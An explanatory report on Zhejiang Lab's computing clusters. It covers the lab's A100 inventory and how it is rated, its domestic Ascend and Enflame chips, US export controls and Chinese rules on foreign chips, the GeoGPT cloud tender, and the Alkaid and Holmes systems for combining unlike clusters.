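# Zhejiang Lab's compute clusters, chips and computing power networks

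## What is Zhejiang Lab, and how much computing equipment has it built?

Zhejiang Lab is a state-run research institute in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province in eastern China. The province founded it in September 2017. Zhong Lun, a law firm that advised the lab on an open-source release, describes it as a non-profit institution funded by the provincial government. Its Chinese name is Zhijiang (之江), so some English pages call it Zhijiang Lab, and several of its machines have "Zhijiang" in their names. The lab builds computing infrastructure for science and trains AI models that it opens to outside researchers. GeoGPT, its language model for the earth sciences, had served 56,000 researchers in 145 countries by July 2026, according to the Xinhua news agency report *活力中国调研行丨探访之江实验室* (Xu and Huang, 2026).

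The director is Wang Jian, who earlier founded Alibaba's cloud business, and the Communist Party secretary is Tong Guili. At first the lab worked in many fields. When *Zhejiang Daily* (2022) reported on its largest presentation of results up to then, the article covered a device for measuring extremely weak forces and a laser tool for carving chips alongside the computing work. In July 2023 the lab decided to concentrate on intelligent computing, meaning AI and the machines that run it, a change it calls its "second founding". Jiang Yun (2026), in *改革进行时丨之江实验室的“二次创业”*, describes the old structure as 32 research centers that each kept their projects, money and staff to themselves. The lab replaced them with eight centers and set up four departments that draw people from all the centers for large tasks. One department builds computing clusters, and the others handle data, scientific models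 and a constellation of computing satellites, of which 17 were in orbit by November 2026.

### Units and ratings

Computing capacity in AI is the number of floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a machine can perform in a second. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second, and one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS. Most of this capacity comes from accelerators, which are chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Huawei's Ascend processors. Chinese sources usually count accelerators in "cards" and call a data center that consists mainly of accelerators an intelligent computing center.

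A computing speed means little without the precision of the arithmetic. Physical simulation often needs 64-bit numbers, and the best-known supercomputer ranking uses them. AI models can use much less precise numbers, and Chinese figures for AI capacity usually assume 16-bit arithmetic (FP16), which an AI chip performs many times faster. Some Nvidia chips can double their speed again by skipping zeros when two of every four neighboring weights in a model are zero. Nvidia publishes a "sparse" rating for this case and a "dense" rating for ordinary data. Developers seldom train large models this way, so the dense rating is the better guide to what a cluster can train.

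The choice of rating matters a good deal for Zhejiang Lab. Its largest known group of accelerators is 608 Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020. The table multiplies Nvidia's peak ratings for one A100 by 608.

| Type of arithmetic | One A100, trillion operations per second | 608 A100s, thousand trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 19.5 | 12 |
| FP16, dense | 312 | 190 |
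| FP16, sparse | 624 | 379 |
| 8-bit integer, sparse | 1,248 | 759 |
| 4-bit integer, sparse | 2,496 | 1,518 |

All of these are theoretical peaks, and no training run reaches them, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, surveyed industry practice for its 2025 report on AI computing infrastructure, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*. It considers a cluster fairly good if it uses 40 to 50% of its peak during training.

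### The digital reactor

The lab calls its computing hardware, together with the software and services on top of it, the "digital reactor". *天文大数据智能计算与服务平台* (Zhang, 2022), a set of slides from the lab's astronomy team, shows it in layers. Computing facilities are at the bottom. The platform above them has shared data, models and knowledge bases, as well as separate software engines for tasks such as simulation and data analysis. Users are at the top, in fields from materials science and plant breeding to finance and public administration.

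In September 2022, *Zhejiang Daily* reported that the reactor included high-performance clusters, AI clusters and "intelligent supercomputers". It named two machines, Tianmu, a heterogeneous computer, which combines processors of different designs, and Zhijiang Zhiguang ("Light of Zhijiang"), an intelligent supercomputer. The newspaper gave no speed or chip count for either. It called them new computing clusters "within China", a phrase that does not specify who designed their chips. An operating system called Alkaid was meant to connect the machines and assign jobs to them. Work on it began in October 2021, and version 1.0 was in testing when the article appeared.

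The reactor already had users by then. The astronomy platform took in data from FAST, the 500-meter radio telescope in southwestern China, and used deep learning to search them for short bursts of radio waves. *Zhejiang Daily* reported that the platform helped discover the first persistently active fast radio burst source, a finding published in *Nature* in June 2022. Zhang said such work needed computing speeds in the hundreds of PFLOPS, and that FAST produced about 3 petabytes (PB) of data a month, of which the team assumed it would keep a tenth.

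### The inventory of April 2023

The most detailed list of the lab's equipment also comes from the astronomy team, and dates from April 2023. It has four entries:

- 608 Nvidia A100s, with a combined rating of 370 PFLOPS in FP16;
- a separate zone of domestic chips, that is, accelerators from Chinese designers, with 135 PFLOPS;
- 8,000 processor cores for ordinary computing;
- 41 PB of storage.

The storage would hold nearly 14 months of everything FAST records, or about ten years of data if only the tenth that the astronomers meant to keep were stored. The number of A100s also looks plausible, because NVIDIA sells the chip in servers that hold eight, and 608 would fill exactly 76 of them. Other manufacturers also build eight-card servers, so the count doesn't show which model the lab bought.

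The 370 PFLOPS rating works out at about 609 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) for each A100, which is nearly twice the chip's dense FP16 rating of 312 and within 3% of its sparse one. The lab therefore seems to have counted sparsity, though the inventory does not give the method. An 8-bit dense rating would produce the same number, but the team labeled the figure FP16. At the dense FP16 rating, the A100s had a peak of about 190 PFLOPS for training.

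The stated figures for the two groups of accelerators add up to 505 PFLOPS, or about 0.5 EFLOPS. Using the dense rating for the A100s lowers the total to about 325 PFLOPS, if the domestic zone's 135 PFLOPS is a dense FP16 figure, which is uncertain.

### The 10 EFLOPS statement

Seven months before that inventory, *Zhejiang Daily* reported a figure about twenty times larger, saying that Alkaid could bring together computing power that "can reach" 10 EFLOPS. A mistake in the units is unlikely, because the article also writes the number out in Chinese and the two match. 10 EFLOPS would take about 32,000 A100 cards at the dense rating, or 16,000 at the sparse one.

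Counting at a lower precision would not be enough to explain the reported figure. Even at 4 bits with sparsity, the fastest rating in the table, 608 A100s reach about 1.5 million trillion operations a second. If the same changes made the domestic chips four times faster, the total would be about 2 million trillion, a fifth of the reported figure. The newspaper also referred to floating-point operations, while 4-bit arithmetic on an A100 uses integers.

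The 10 EFLOPS figure fits better as a target. Alkaid was still in testing, and just before giving the figure, the article states a goal of losing less than 10% of the clusters' combined speed when joining them. At a 10% loss, 10 usable EFLOPS would require about 11 EFLOPS of hardware. "Can reach" is natural wording for such a design limit, though the newspaper set no date for reaching it and did not call the figure a plan.

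The figure may also have included machines that belonged to others. Alkaid was meant to connect clusters of different kinds, and the article does not limit these to the lab's own. The astronomers may also have left out some of the lab's equipment. Their 2023 inventory does not name Tianmu or Zhijiang Zhiguang, and they might well have listed only the machines they could use. Zhang's slides from July 2022 also suggest that the inventory is incomplete. They stated, in the present tense, that the digital reactor provided EFLOPS-class computing power, which the later inventory does not support even with sparsity counted.

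The 10 EFLOPS figure is most likely the amount of computing power Alkaid was eventually meant to manage, much of it in other institutions' data centers or not yet built. A list of the clusters connected to Alkaid in 2022, with their owners and speeds, would show whether this is right. Without such a list, the figure should not count as installed capacity.

### What the 2023 machines could train

Meta trained LLaMA-65B, a 65-billion-parameter language model released in February 2023, on 2,048 A100s in about 21 days. That is roughly 43,000 card-days of work, which would take 608 A100s about 71 days.

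The estimate assumes that the lab would use its chips as efficiently as Meta did. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so training LLaMA-65B on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. Dividing this by Meta's card-days gives about 147 TFLOPS per A100, or 47% of the dense peak, which is near the top of the range that CAICT considers good. At 30% of peak, the lab would need about 111 days. The estimate also assumes that the lab could reserve every A100 for the whole run, which a shared scientific facility can rarely do.

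In April 2023, the lab could have slowly trained a model of LLaMA's size, but not the largest models. CAICT reports that GPT-4 was trained on 25,000 A100s for 100 days, though OpenAI has not published these figures. The same training would take more than eleven years on 608 cards.

These results agree with CAICT's thresholds. CAICT considers a 100-PFLOPS-class center enough to train or fine-tune models with up to tens of billions of parameters. For training foundation models with 100 billion parameters or more from scratch, it calls for a high-end cluster of 10,000 cards running at EFLOPS speeds. LLaMA-65B is in the smaller class of models, and Zhejiang Lab's 2023 equipment put it in the smaller class of computing centers.

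The lab did not have to leave that class to develop GeoGPT. According to ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a collection of projects from the UN telecommunications agency, the GeoGPT models build on Llama, Qwen, Mixtral and DeepSeek R1. Other developers had already completed the first stage of training, which CAICT says takes 90 to 99% of the computing used to train a large model. The lab added later stages of training, so GeoGPT's wide use is poor evidence that the lab has a large cluster.

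The lab's 021 model, a foundation model for science, has 236 billion parameters, and according to Jiang the lab trained it from scratch. The nearest comparison in CAICT's study is Alibaba's Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens with a 10,000-card cluster. Qwen3 uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for any one token, which greatly reduces the computation needed. By the rule of thumb, such a run would still take about 20 months on 608 A100s at Meta's efficiency. The design of 021 may differ, and training on far fewer tokens would take proportionally less time. Still, the model's size suggests that the lab had access to considerably more hardware than it listed in 2023, though how much more is unclear. Zhejiang Lab (2026), a set of slides presented in March 2026 by the lab's astronomy and earth-science center, names 021, GeoGPT and the astronomy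 model OneAstronomy but gives no hardware figures. None has been found elsewhere for GeoGPT or 021.

### The 10,000-card cluster

Jiang reported in November 2026 that the lab's cluster department had led the construction of the first high-performance 10,000-card cluster at the "Zhejiang New-type Computing Center", in 203 days. This indicates the scale of the lab's work since 2023, because the construction must have taken place between the reorganization that began in July 2023 and the date of the article. The report does not say that the lab owns the cluster, and the cluster's owner, chips, speed and completion date have not been found.

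Two comparisons give a rough range for the cluster's speed. Ten thousand A100s would have a dense FP16 rating of 3.1 EFLOPS. China Mobile's center in Harbin, which CAICT puts in the 10,000-card class, has 6.93 EFLOPS, though that class may well include centers with more than 10,000 cards. If the Zhejiang cluster falls in that range, it has about six to fourteen times the capacity of the 2023 inventory, taking the ratings at face value, and it meets CAICT's threshold for training models like 021. It is not known whether the lab trained 021 there.

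No capacity figure has been found for the data center on the lab's Nanhu campus either. The World Internet Conference (2025) describes a similarly named "Nanhu Computing Framework", software for training models on clusters of 10,000 GPUs, and reports that such a cluster was available 97% of the time. Zhejiang Lab is one of the organizations that initiated the conference, but the conference does not name the framework's developer in its description, so these figures should not be attributed to the lab.

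Other Chinese facilities have since grown much larger. Hangzhou officials announced in April 2026 that the city had 56 EFLOPS of AI computing, the second-highest total in the country, according to a notice on the city's website, *Hangzhou's AI computing power ranks 2nd in China* (2026). The lab's 0.5 EFLOPS in 2023 would be less than 1% of that. The comparison is loose because the figures are three years apart and the city's is given without a numerical precision. A 10,000-card cluster in the range above would equal between a twentieth and an eighth of the city's total, though it may not be in Hangzhou.

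Some other Chinese machines built for science have far more chips than Zhejiang Lab's. The national supercomputing network's core node in Zhengzhou, in central China, started trial operation in February 2026 with over 30,000 domestic accelerators and had 60,000 by April, according to state media reports carried by the World Internet Conference. That is six times the card count of the new Zhejiang cluster and almost a hundred times the number of A100s in the 2023 inventory, although domestic accelerators and A100s differ in speed. By October China also had its first cluster of 100,000 domestic cards, the Sugon 8000, which handles both 64-bit simulation and AI training. CCTV News's *我国首个十万卡AI 超集群 “能装一个宇宙”* (2026) reported its completion that year.

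## Which chips does the lab use, and what did export controls change?

In April 2023 Zhejiang Lab had 608 Nvidia A100s and a domestic zone with 135 PFLOPS. The domestic zone used Huawei's Ascend chips and chips from Enflame, a Shanghai designer that sells mainly to the internet company Tencent. The split between the two is not public. Huawei announced its Ascend 910 in 2019 with an FP16 speed of 256 TFLOPS, and at that speed the zone would need about 530 chips. In an April 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, part of its application to list there, Enflame put its first chip in the 100-TFLOPS class and its second at twice that. The domestic zone therefore probably had about as many accelerators as the Nvidia zone, or more.

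The domestic share of the lab's AI capacity depends on how the A100s are rated. The lab rates them at 370 PFLOPS, following Nvidia's practice of advertising the sparse rating, which is 5 PFLOPS for an eight-card A100 server. By that measure, domestic chips provided 135 of 505 PFLOPS, or about 27%. With the A100s' dense rating of 190 PFLOPS, the share is about 42%, which is the better estimate if the 135 PFLOPS is also a dense FP16 figure. If the lab used 8-bit speeds for the domestic chips, their FP16 capacity would be about half as large, and the share would be about 26%.

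Even the lower share probably overstates what the domestic chips could do for large language models. Enflame began mass production of its third generation in June 2024, so the lab's Enflame chips must have been first or second generation. Enflame designed the second generation for older and smaller kinds of AI model, and told the exchange that the chips were too slow and had too little memory once ChatGPT had changed the market. Programmers could get a large model to run on these chips, but no software tuning would make it fast enough for practical use. At the end of 2023 the company wrote down its unsold second-generation stock by 126 million yuan.

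A chip called "domestic" has a Chinese designer, but its manufacturing or supplies may be foreign. TSMC in Taiwan made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei until US rules stopped it from doing so in September 2020, and Enflame still depends on foreign suppliers for some key materials and services.

### Moving a model to a domestic chip

Developers usually write AI models in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks the model down into operators: matrix multiplication, attention and several hundred others. On an Nvidia chip, the framework hands these to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which has a fast, tested version of nearly every one. A domestic chip can't run CUDA code directly. Moving a model to it takes work at four levels:

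- The framework needs an extension that sends its operators to the new chip.
- Each operator the model uses needs a version for that chip, and engineers must write any that are missing.
- A compiler has to translate the code into the chip's own instructions and arrange the work so that the chip isn't left waiting for data.
- For training on many cards, a communication library has to combine the results from all of them after each step. Nvidia and Huawei each have their own.

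Then the engineers have to check the results. Small differences in rounding can add up over a long training run, so a model that runs without errors may still learn badly.

Enflame says that one person can now move a moderately difficult CUDA application to its chips in one day. The company had a reason to give a low number, because the exchange had asked whether the difficulty of leaving CUDA put customers off. Its examples are finished products, such as a photo app feature that changes people's clothes. Adopting the chips may take much longer than the one-day figure implies. According to the same document, Tencent tests and validates Enflame's products for five to six months before using them, and buyers for computing centers take one to six months.

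The cost has still fallen since 2023. Most developers now build on about ten families of base models with similar designs, so a chip company can cover most uses by preparing its operators for those models. Enflame has about 1,600 optimized operators. Nvidia still has a large lead, with more than 4 million CUDA developers by Enflame's count. *大模型时代我国高密度算力安全及发展研究* (Wang Zhihong, Gong Zhenwei, Wu Lili and colleagues, 2026), a review of computing security in a Chinese engineering journal, still describes the country's AI software as incomplete and highly dependent on foreign tools. It attributes this partly to how few people use and improve the open-source versions.

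At Zhejiang Lab, much of this work would have fallen to scientists who had other work to do. According to a 2022 *Zhejiang Daily* article, one reason for building the digital reactor was that users had to adapt to each kind of hardware and sometimes write special software for it, which wasted computing power. *Data reactor meets fusion reactor* (2023), a conference abstract about using the lab's system for nuclear fusion research, also calls the mix of hardware an obstacle for researchers, though it describes a mix of ordinary processors and GPUs.

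Zhejiang Lab is not known to have said that it trained any model on domestic chips. By late 2025 other organizations were doing so on a large scale. The payments company Ant Group trains models on a domestic cluster of 10,000 cards, and one of its executives said that training jobs there were more than 98% stable (Bo, *2025乌镇互联网峰会*, 2025). In December 2025 Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened a Huawei-based platform with 633 PFLOPS, nearly five times the 2023 rating of Zhejiang Lab's domestic zone (Pandaily, *Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei Unveil “Zhiyuan-1,” a National Benchmark*, 2025). Enflame, which would gain from saying otherwise, told the exchange in 2026 that foreign chips still dominated the training of models with a trillion parameters. The lab's 021 model is much smaller, with 236 billion parameters.

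### The US export controls

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China. Nvidia made this public five days later. On October 7, the Commerce Department issued a general rule for chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then sold China the A800, an A100 with data exchange slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, a similarly slowed H100.

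The department closed that route on October 17, 2023, by replacing the link-speed test with a limit on processing performance. It calculates performance by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a license, as do some slower chips with high performance for their area. The department uses dense speeds, so an A100 or A800 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, just over the limit.

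Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about half the limit but had twice the A100's memory bandwidth, which is important for running trained models. In April 2025 the U.S. government required a license for it too. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licenses, and in August the company agreed to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much faster H200, for a 25% share. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule letting officials consider sales to China case by case if the chips score below 21,000 and have less than 6.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

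The table uses the speeds and bandwidths that Enflame gave the exchange.

| Chip | Dense FP16, TFLOPS | Score under the US rule | Memory bandwidth, TB per second | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | License required since August 2022 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | License required since August 2022 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | License required since April 2025; US agreed to grant licenses from July 2025 |
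| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

It has not been confirmed whether the January terms were still in force in late 2026.

Zhejiang Lab could not easily buy more A100s after the export controls of August 2022. It could still lawfully buy Nvidia's A800s for about another year, and its H20s from 2024 until April 2025, but there is no record that it bought either. The lab had 608 A100s in April 2023, and it may have bought some of them after the controls began, since Chinese resellers kept supplying the chip. According to Reuters, the China Coal Research Institute was still openly looking for four A100 servers in June 2024.

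These rules apply to the chips, whoever in China is buying. The Entity List is a separate US measure that requires suppliers to get a license before sending a much wider range of American goods to named organizations. No listing of Zhejiang Lab has been found. When Reuters published a list of eleven Chinese institutions seeking restricted US technology in 2024, it noted that one was on the Entity List and that a department of another was on a milder watch list, but it mentioned no such listing for the lab. This is only weak evidence of the lab's current status, because the US has added many Chinese organizations since.

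### China's own limits

Beijing has also restricted the use of foreign chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over an alleged back door in the H20, which Nvidia denied building. In November, Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers were refusing the H200, and then that Beijing had approved a first batch for large internet companies.

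Wang and colleagues go further, proposing compulsory shares of domestic parts and a grading system that controls what each computing center may install. Under their proposal, foreign chips that China can't yet replace would have to pass security tests covering their design, manufacture and assembly.

The November guidance matters more to Zhejiang Lab than the reopening of H200 sales. The lab is a provincial institution, so its new data centers would probably count as state-funded, and a US license would help little if Beijing did not allow the purchase. The reported guidance covered new and unfinished projects, so the lab could presumably keep its old A100s. The 10,000-card cluster is harder to judge because its construction dates are unknown. Its cards are very likely domestic if work began after the guidance, but they could be H20s if work began in 2024.

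### The GeoGPT tender

The clearest sign that the lab ran short of computing power is a tender document it published for GeoGPT in April 2024. The lab planned to spend 184,000 yuan (about $25,760) on Amazon's cloud service because the model could not get enough computing power from Alibaba. In the full Reuters report, carried by VOA as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, a lab spokesperson said that the lab had not gone through with the purchase, but did not answer questions about why or how GeoGPT had met its needs instead. Alibaba's cloud unit did not comment, and Reuters could not independently establish whether the purchase took place.

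The 184,000 yuan was far too little to train a large model from scratch. Another buyer on the Reuters list, the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, paid 196,000 yuan that month to use one server with eight A100s for four months. At that price, 184,000 yuan would have bought about 900 days on one A100, or a day and a half on all 608 of the lab's own. Meta used nearly fifty times as much computing to train LLaMA-65B. Amazon's prices may have been quite different, but not by enough to change that conclusion. The money could have paid for a short round of further training, or for running GeoGPT for its users.

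It's also not certain that the lab wanted restricted chips. Reuters listed it among the institutions interested in AI models and computing power through Amazon, separately from those that wanted advanced chips there. By contrast, the University of Science and Technology of China's institute in Suzhou explicitly asked for 500 cloud servers, each with eight A100s.

Still, the tender shows that GeoGPT depended at least partly on Alibaba's machines a year after the lab had listed more than 600 A100s of its own. Those cards may have been in use for other research, or the lab may have preferred a commercial cloud for a service with users abroad. US controls probably contributed to the shortage. In November 2023, a month after the second round of rules, Alibaba abandoned plans to spin off its cloud business and said the new restrictions could hurt the unit's ability to serve customers. But demand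 for AI computing was also growing very quickly at the time, and the lab did not say why Alibaba had run short.

The purchase would have been lawful because the US rules covered the export or transfer of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents time on a chip in an American company's data center does not receive the chip. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers training large models. A bill introduced in Congress that April would have let the department regulate remote access directly.

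The rules on cloud access to chips were still largely unsettled in early 2026. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they might need a license if they knew a Chinese customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud access, but the bill still needed Senate approval. At that point the chip rules still allowed ordinary civilian purchases like the lab's. No later change was found, though there may have been one.

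### Why the lab turned to domestic chips

The export controls cannot be the reason the lab built the Tianmu and Zhijiang Zhiguang clusters. *Zhejiang Daily* described both on September 9, 2022, a month before the October rule and two weeks after the government's letter to Nvidia, which is too little time to plan, buy and install a cluster. The newspaper did not say who designed their chips, and neither cluster can be matched with the domestic zone in the 2023 inventory, so it is unclear whether either used Chinese chips. The controls may still explain why the lab bought Ascend and Enflame chips, which could have arrived at any time up to April 2023.

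The lab had reasons to worry about American supplies well before August 2022. The US put Huawei and several Chinese supercomputer companies on the Entity List in 2019, and added four of China's national supercomputing centers in April 2021. A state laboratory planning large computers could see that it might be listed next. If the lab bought domestic chips in case it lost access to American ones, US policy was a cause even if the purchase came before any rule on the A100.

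There is no direct evidence that the lab thought this way, and no known statement by its leaders explains the choice of Ascend or Enflame. The 2022 article is mildly informative because it discusses foreign dependence in its section on the lab's laser tool for carving chips, where a researcher complains that other countries control the technology for making the masks used in ordinary chip production. The section on computing contains no such complaint and discusses convenience and waste.

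Industrial policy is at least as plausible a cause. Enflame told the exchange that telecom operators, government bodies and state-owned companies need domestic chips to comply with policy, and that public computing centers buy according to policy and budgets. In *实验物理垃圾佬的高性能 GPU 集群*, a set of slides on building a GPU cluster for experimental physics, Wu (2025) quotes a colleague who says that using domestic technology makes it easier to win national research grants. That is one physicist's opinion, but the incentive it describes would also have existed without US controls.

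Price is harder to judge because what Zhejiang Lab paid for any of its chips is unknown. The same colleague reports that financial firms had driven second-hand A100s up to 200,000 yuan each by early November 2025. At that price, one five-year-old card would have cost more than the whole GeoGPT tender. US export controls helped make such cards scarce, which partly explains the price. The Chinese chipmaker Enflame gave discounts to some public projects. It earned a gross margin of 17.5% on one computing center in a national hub city, compared with about 37 to 42% on two others.

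The evidence suggests that the controls made it much harder for the lab to go back to Nvidia chips, but probably did not start its use of domestic ones. Before August 2022 the lab could choose Nvidia for training and buy Chinese chips for reasons of policy or caution. Afterwards each new Nvidia purchase depended on which chip Washington allowed that year and, since late 2025, on Beijing's permission as well. Domestic suppliers had also become more capable. The national science cluster in Zhengzhou runs on a high-speed network that its maker, Sugon, calls the first of its kind developed in China, according to Henan Provincial Government's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). The purchase contracts for the lab's Ascend and Enflame chips would test this explanation. The A100 ban cannot have been the reason for buying them if the lab signed the contracts before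 August 26, 2022, but it would be the most likely reason if the lab signed them the following winter.

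## How does the lab make unlike clusters work together?

Sharing a mix of Nvidia, Huawei and Enflame accelerators raises two problems for Zhejiang Lab. The first is sending each job to a cluster that suits it, which is the purpose of the lab's operating system, Alkaid. The second is spreading a single training run over several clusters, which is much harder because the chips have to exchange data at every step. The lab's best-documented attempt at this is Holmes, a training framework that Yang, Wang and colleagues presented in a December 2023 paper of the same name.

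The two projects share people. Fei Yang, the paper's first author, presented Alkaid to fusion researchers in November 2023, and the corresponding author, Pan Aimin, was the digital reactor's chief architect. But no known source describes Holmes as part of Alkaid.

### Sending each job to a suitable cluster

The lab began building Alkaid in October 2021 and named it after the star at the end of the Big Dipper's handle, called Yaoguang in Chinese. Alkaid's work has four parts.

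The first task is to connect the machines. In 2022 *Zhejiang Daily* described a "resource connector" that brings the different clusters into one pool, so users don't have to learn how each machine works.

The lab also packages software so that researchers don't have to install and adapt it themselves. By late 2023 Alkaid included hundreds of packaged computing frameworks, software modules and applications, according to *Data reactor meets fusion reactor*. Scientists could start an existing program without writing any code, or build their own with a little code.

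Alkaid also follows set policies to deliver data to particular clusters and to nodes, the individual servers within them. Scientific data can be slow to move, so it is often quicker to run a job where its data already is. Copying the 3 PB that the FAST telescope produces in a month would take about 11 days at 25 gigabits per second (Gbps), the speed of the Ethernet links in the Holmes experiments.

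The last part is scheduling, or assigning each task to a machine. Fusion research, for example, needs simulation, diagnostics, plasma control and AI, and some of the lab's clusters suit scientific computing while others suit AI. The public descriptions don't include Alkaid's rules for assigning tasks, although *Zhejiang Daily* reported that AI was at the core of the system.

The lab aims to lose less than 10% of the clusters' capacity when combining them. The newspaper did not report how the lab would check this, and no measured result is known. The target seems fairly easy to meet when the clusters run separate jobs, since clusters that never exchange data lose little capacity by sharing a scheduler.

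Better scheduling can also bring idle capacity into use. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, studied Alibaba's clusters of unlike GPUs, where the share of GPUs assigned to jobs rose from 68% to 93%. With 608 GPUs, the same increase would mean about 150 more assigned to jobs. There is no comparable figure for Alkaid.

One job that ran in practice was the astronomy team's search for pulsars, which are spinning remnants of stars that send regular radio pulses. Gas between the stars delays the lower frequencies by an unknown amount, so a search usually tries many possible delays and looks for a repeating signal in each. Different chips can test different delays, or different parts of a recording, with hardly any communication. The lab's system could assign 220 GPUs to one such task, about 36% of the number of A100s it had in April 2023. It is unclear whether all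 220 were in one cluster, so the search is evidence that the lab could run a large, easily divided job, but only weak evidence that Alkaid could combine clusters.

### Three ways to divide a training run

A language model consists of a stack of layers containing billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In each training step the chips run a batch of examples through the layers, measure the error, and calculate how each parameter should change to reduce it. These corrections are the gradients. There are three common ways to divide this work, and large training runs often combine them:

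- In data parallelism, each worker has a copy of the model and processes different examples. The workers then have to combine their gradients, so that all the copies change in the same way.
- In pipeline parallelism, each worker holds some of the layers. It passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the worker with the next layers, and corrections come back the other way.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculations inside each layer. They have to combine their partial results in every layer, on the way forward and on the way back.

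Combining gradients can take much longer than passing activations between workers in a pipeline. A model with 3.6 billion parameters has 7.2 GB of gradients, at two bytes each. The usual method of combining them moves nearly twice that amount per worker, or about 14 GB, which takes about 4.6 seconds at 25 Gbps and 0.6 seconds at 200 Gbps. In pipeline parallelism, a worker might pass on a 50 MB block of activations, enough for four texts of 2,048 tokens in a model of this size. That takes about 16 milliseconds at 25 Gbps. Even a dozen blocks would take only 0.2 seconds, and the chips can calculate while the data travels.

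Holmes therefore uses the slow Ethernet between clusters only for pipeline parallelism. It keeps data parallelism inside a cluster, where the machines have fast network cards. Tensor parallelism stays inside a single node, where A100s can exchange up to 600 gigabytes a second over Nvidia's NVLink.

### How Holmes assigns the work

Fast clusters usually use RDMA, which lets one machine read another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. Its two main versions, InfiniBand and RoCE, are incompatible. Ordinary training frameworks set up one kind of communication for the whole run, so if some machines have InfiniBand cards and others have RoCE cards, all of them fall back to Ethernet. Even two machines with identical fast cards then exchange gradients over the slow network.

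Holmes avoids this by setting up a separate channel for each group of GPUs. Suppose a run has 16 GPUs in an InfiniBand cluster and 16 in a RoCE cluster, and the model is split into two stages. Holmes numbers the GPUs, starting with the InfiniBand cluster. GPUs 1 to 16 hold copies of the first stage and combine their gradients over InfiniBand. GPUs 17 to 32 hold copies of the second stage and use RoCE. GPU 1 forms a pipeline with GPU 17, GPU 2 with GPU 18, and so on, and these pairs communicate over Ethernet. To make this automatic, Yang and colleagues modified Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, and its training framework, Megatron-LM.

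Holmes can also divide the layers unevenly, because a pipeline moves at the speed of its slowest stage. It gives the InfiniBand stage a share of the layers based on that cluster's measured speed:

InfiniBand layers = 1.05 × InfiniBand speed ÷ (InfiniBand speed + RoCE speed) × total layers, rounded down.

Yang and colleagues set the factor to 1.05 for their tests, and users can adjust it to allow for communication and memory. With speeds of 197 and 160 TFLOPS per GPU and a 30-layer model, the formula assigns 17 layers to the InfiniBand stage and the remaining 13 to the other.

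### What the tests found

In the baseline test, Yang and colleagues trained a 3.6-billion-parameter model on 32 A100s and changed only the network. Each GPU reached 197 TFLOPS on InfiniBand, 160 on RoCE and 122 on Ethernet. InfiniBand and RoCE both ran at 200 Gbps, so bandwidth can't explain the difference between them, and the researchers don't give a cause. At the reported rates, one training step took about 7.7 seconds on InfiniBand and 12.5 on Ethernet. The 4.8-second difference is close to the 4 seconds in the illustration above, but partly by luck, because the illustration leaves out the division of the model into stages.

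These speeds appear to count some calculations that GPUs repeat to save memory. Excluding those repeats, the InfiniBand result would be about 148 TFLOPS, or 47% of the A100's dense peak, about what Meta achieved with LLaMA-65B.

In the mixed tests, half of the nodes had InfiniBand and half had RoCE, with only Ethernet between the two halves. The table gives speeds in TFLOPS per GPU for the smallest and largest workloads. Its last column compares the mixed speed with the average of the InfiniBand and RoCE speeds. These runs did not yet use the uneven division of layers.

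| Model and examples per step | GPUs | InfiniBand | RoCE | Mixed | Ethernet | Mixed speed, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 billion parameters, 768 | 32 | 197 | 160 | 149 | 122 | 17% lower |
| 3.6 billion parameters, 768 | 48 | 188 | 151 | 129 | 99 | 24% lower |
| 3.6 billion parameters, 768 | 64 | 148 | 145 | 112 | 83 | 24% lower |
| 7.5 billion parameters, 2,688 | 32 | 233 | 201 | 200 | 180 | 8% lower |
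| 7.5 billion parameters, 2,688 | 48 | 228 | 193 | 187 | 168 | 11% lower |
| 7.5 billion parameters, 2,688 | 64 | 196 | 194 | 177 | 158 | 9% lower |

Across all twelve combinations of workload and cluster size in the paper, the mixed clusters were 11 to 35% faster than clusters using Ethernet alone. They performed best when each step processed many examples, because the GPUs then do more work between exchanges of gradients. Yang and colleagues describe the mixed speeds as close to those on a single fast network, which is fair for the larger workloads but overstates the result for the smallest. The InfiniBand speeds also dropped sharply between 48 and 64 GPUs, which the paper does not explain. This drop makes the mixed clusters look better by comparison at 64 GPUs.

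The loss was below 10% in only two of the twelve cases. Alkaid may still have met its target, which the lab may have intended only for separate jobs. But these are the lab's only figures that come close to testing the idea, and they suggest that a single training run would often lose more than 10%.

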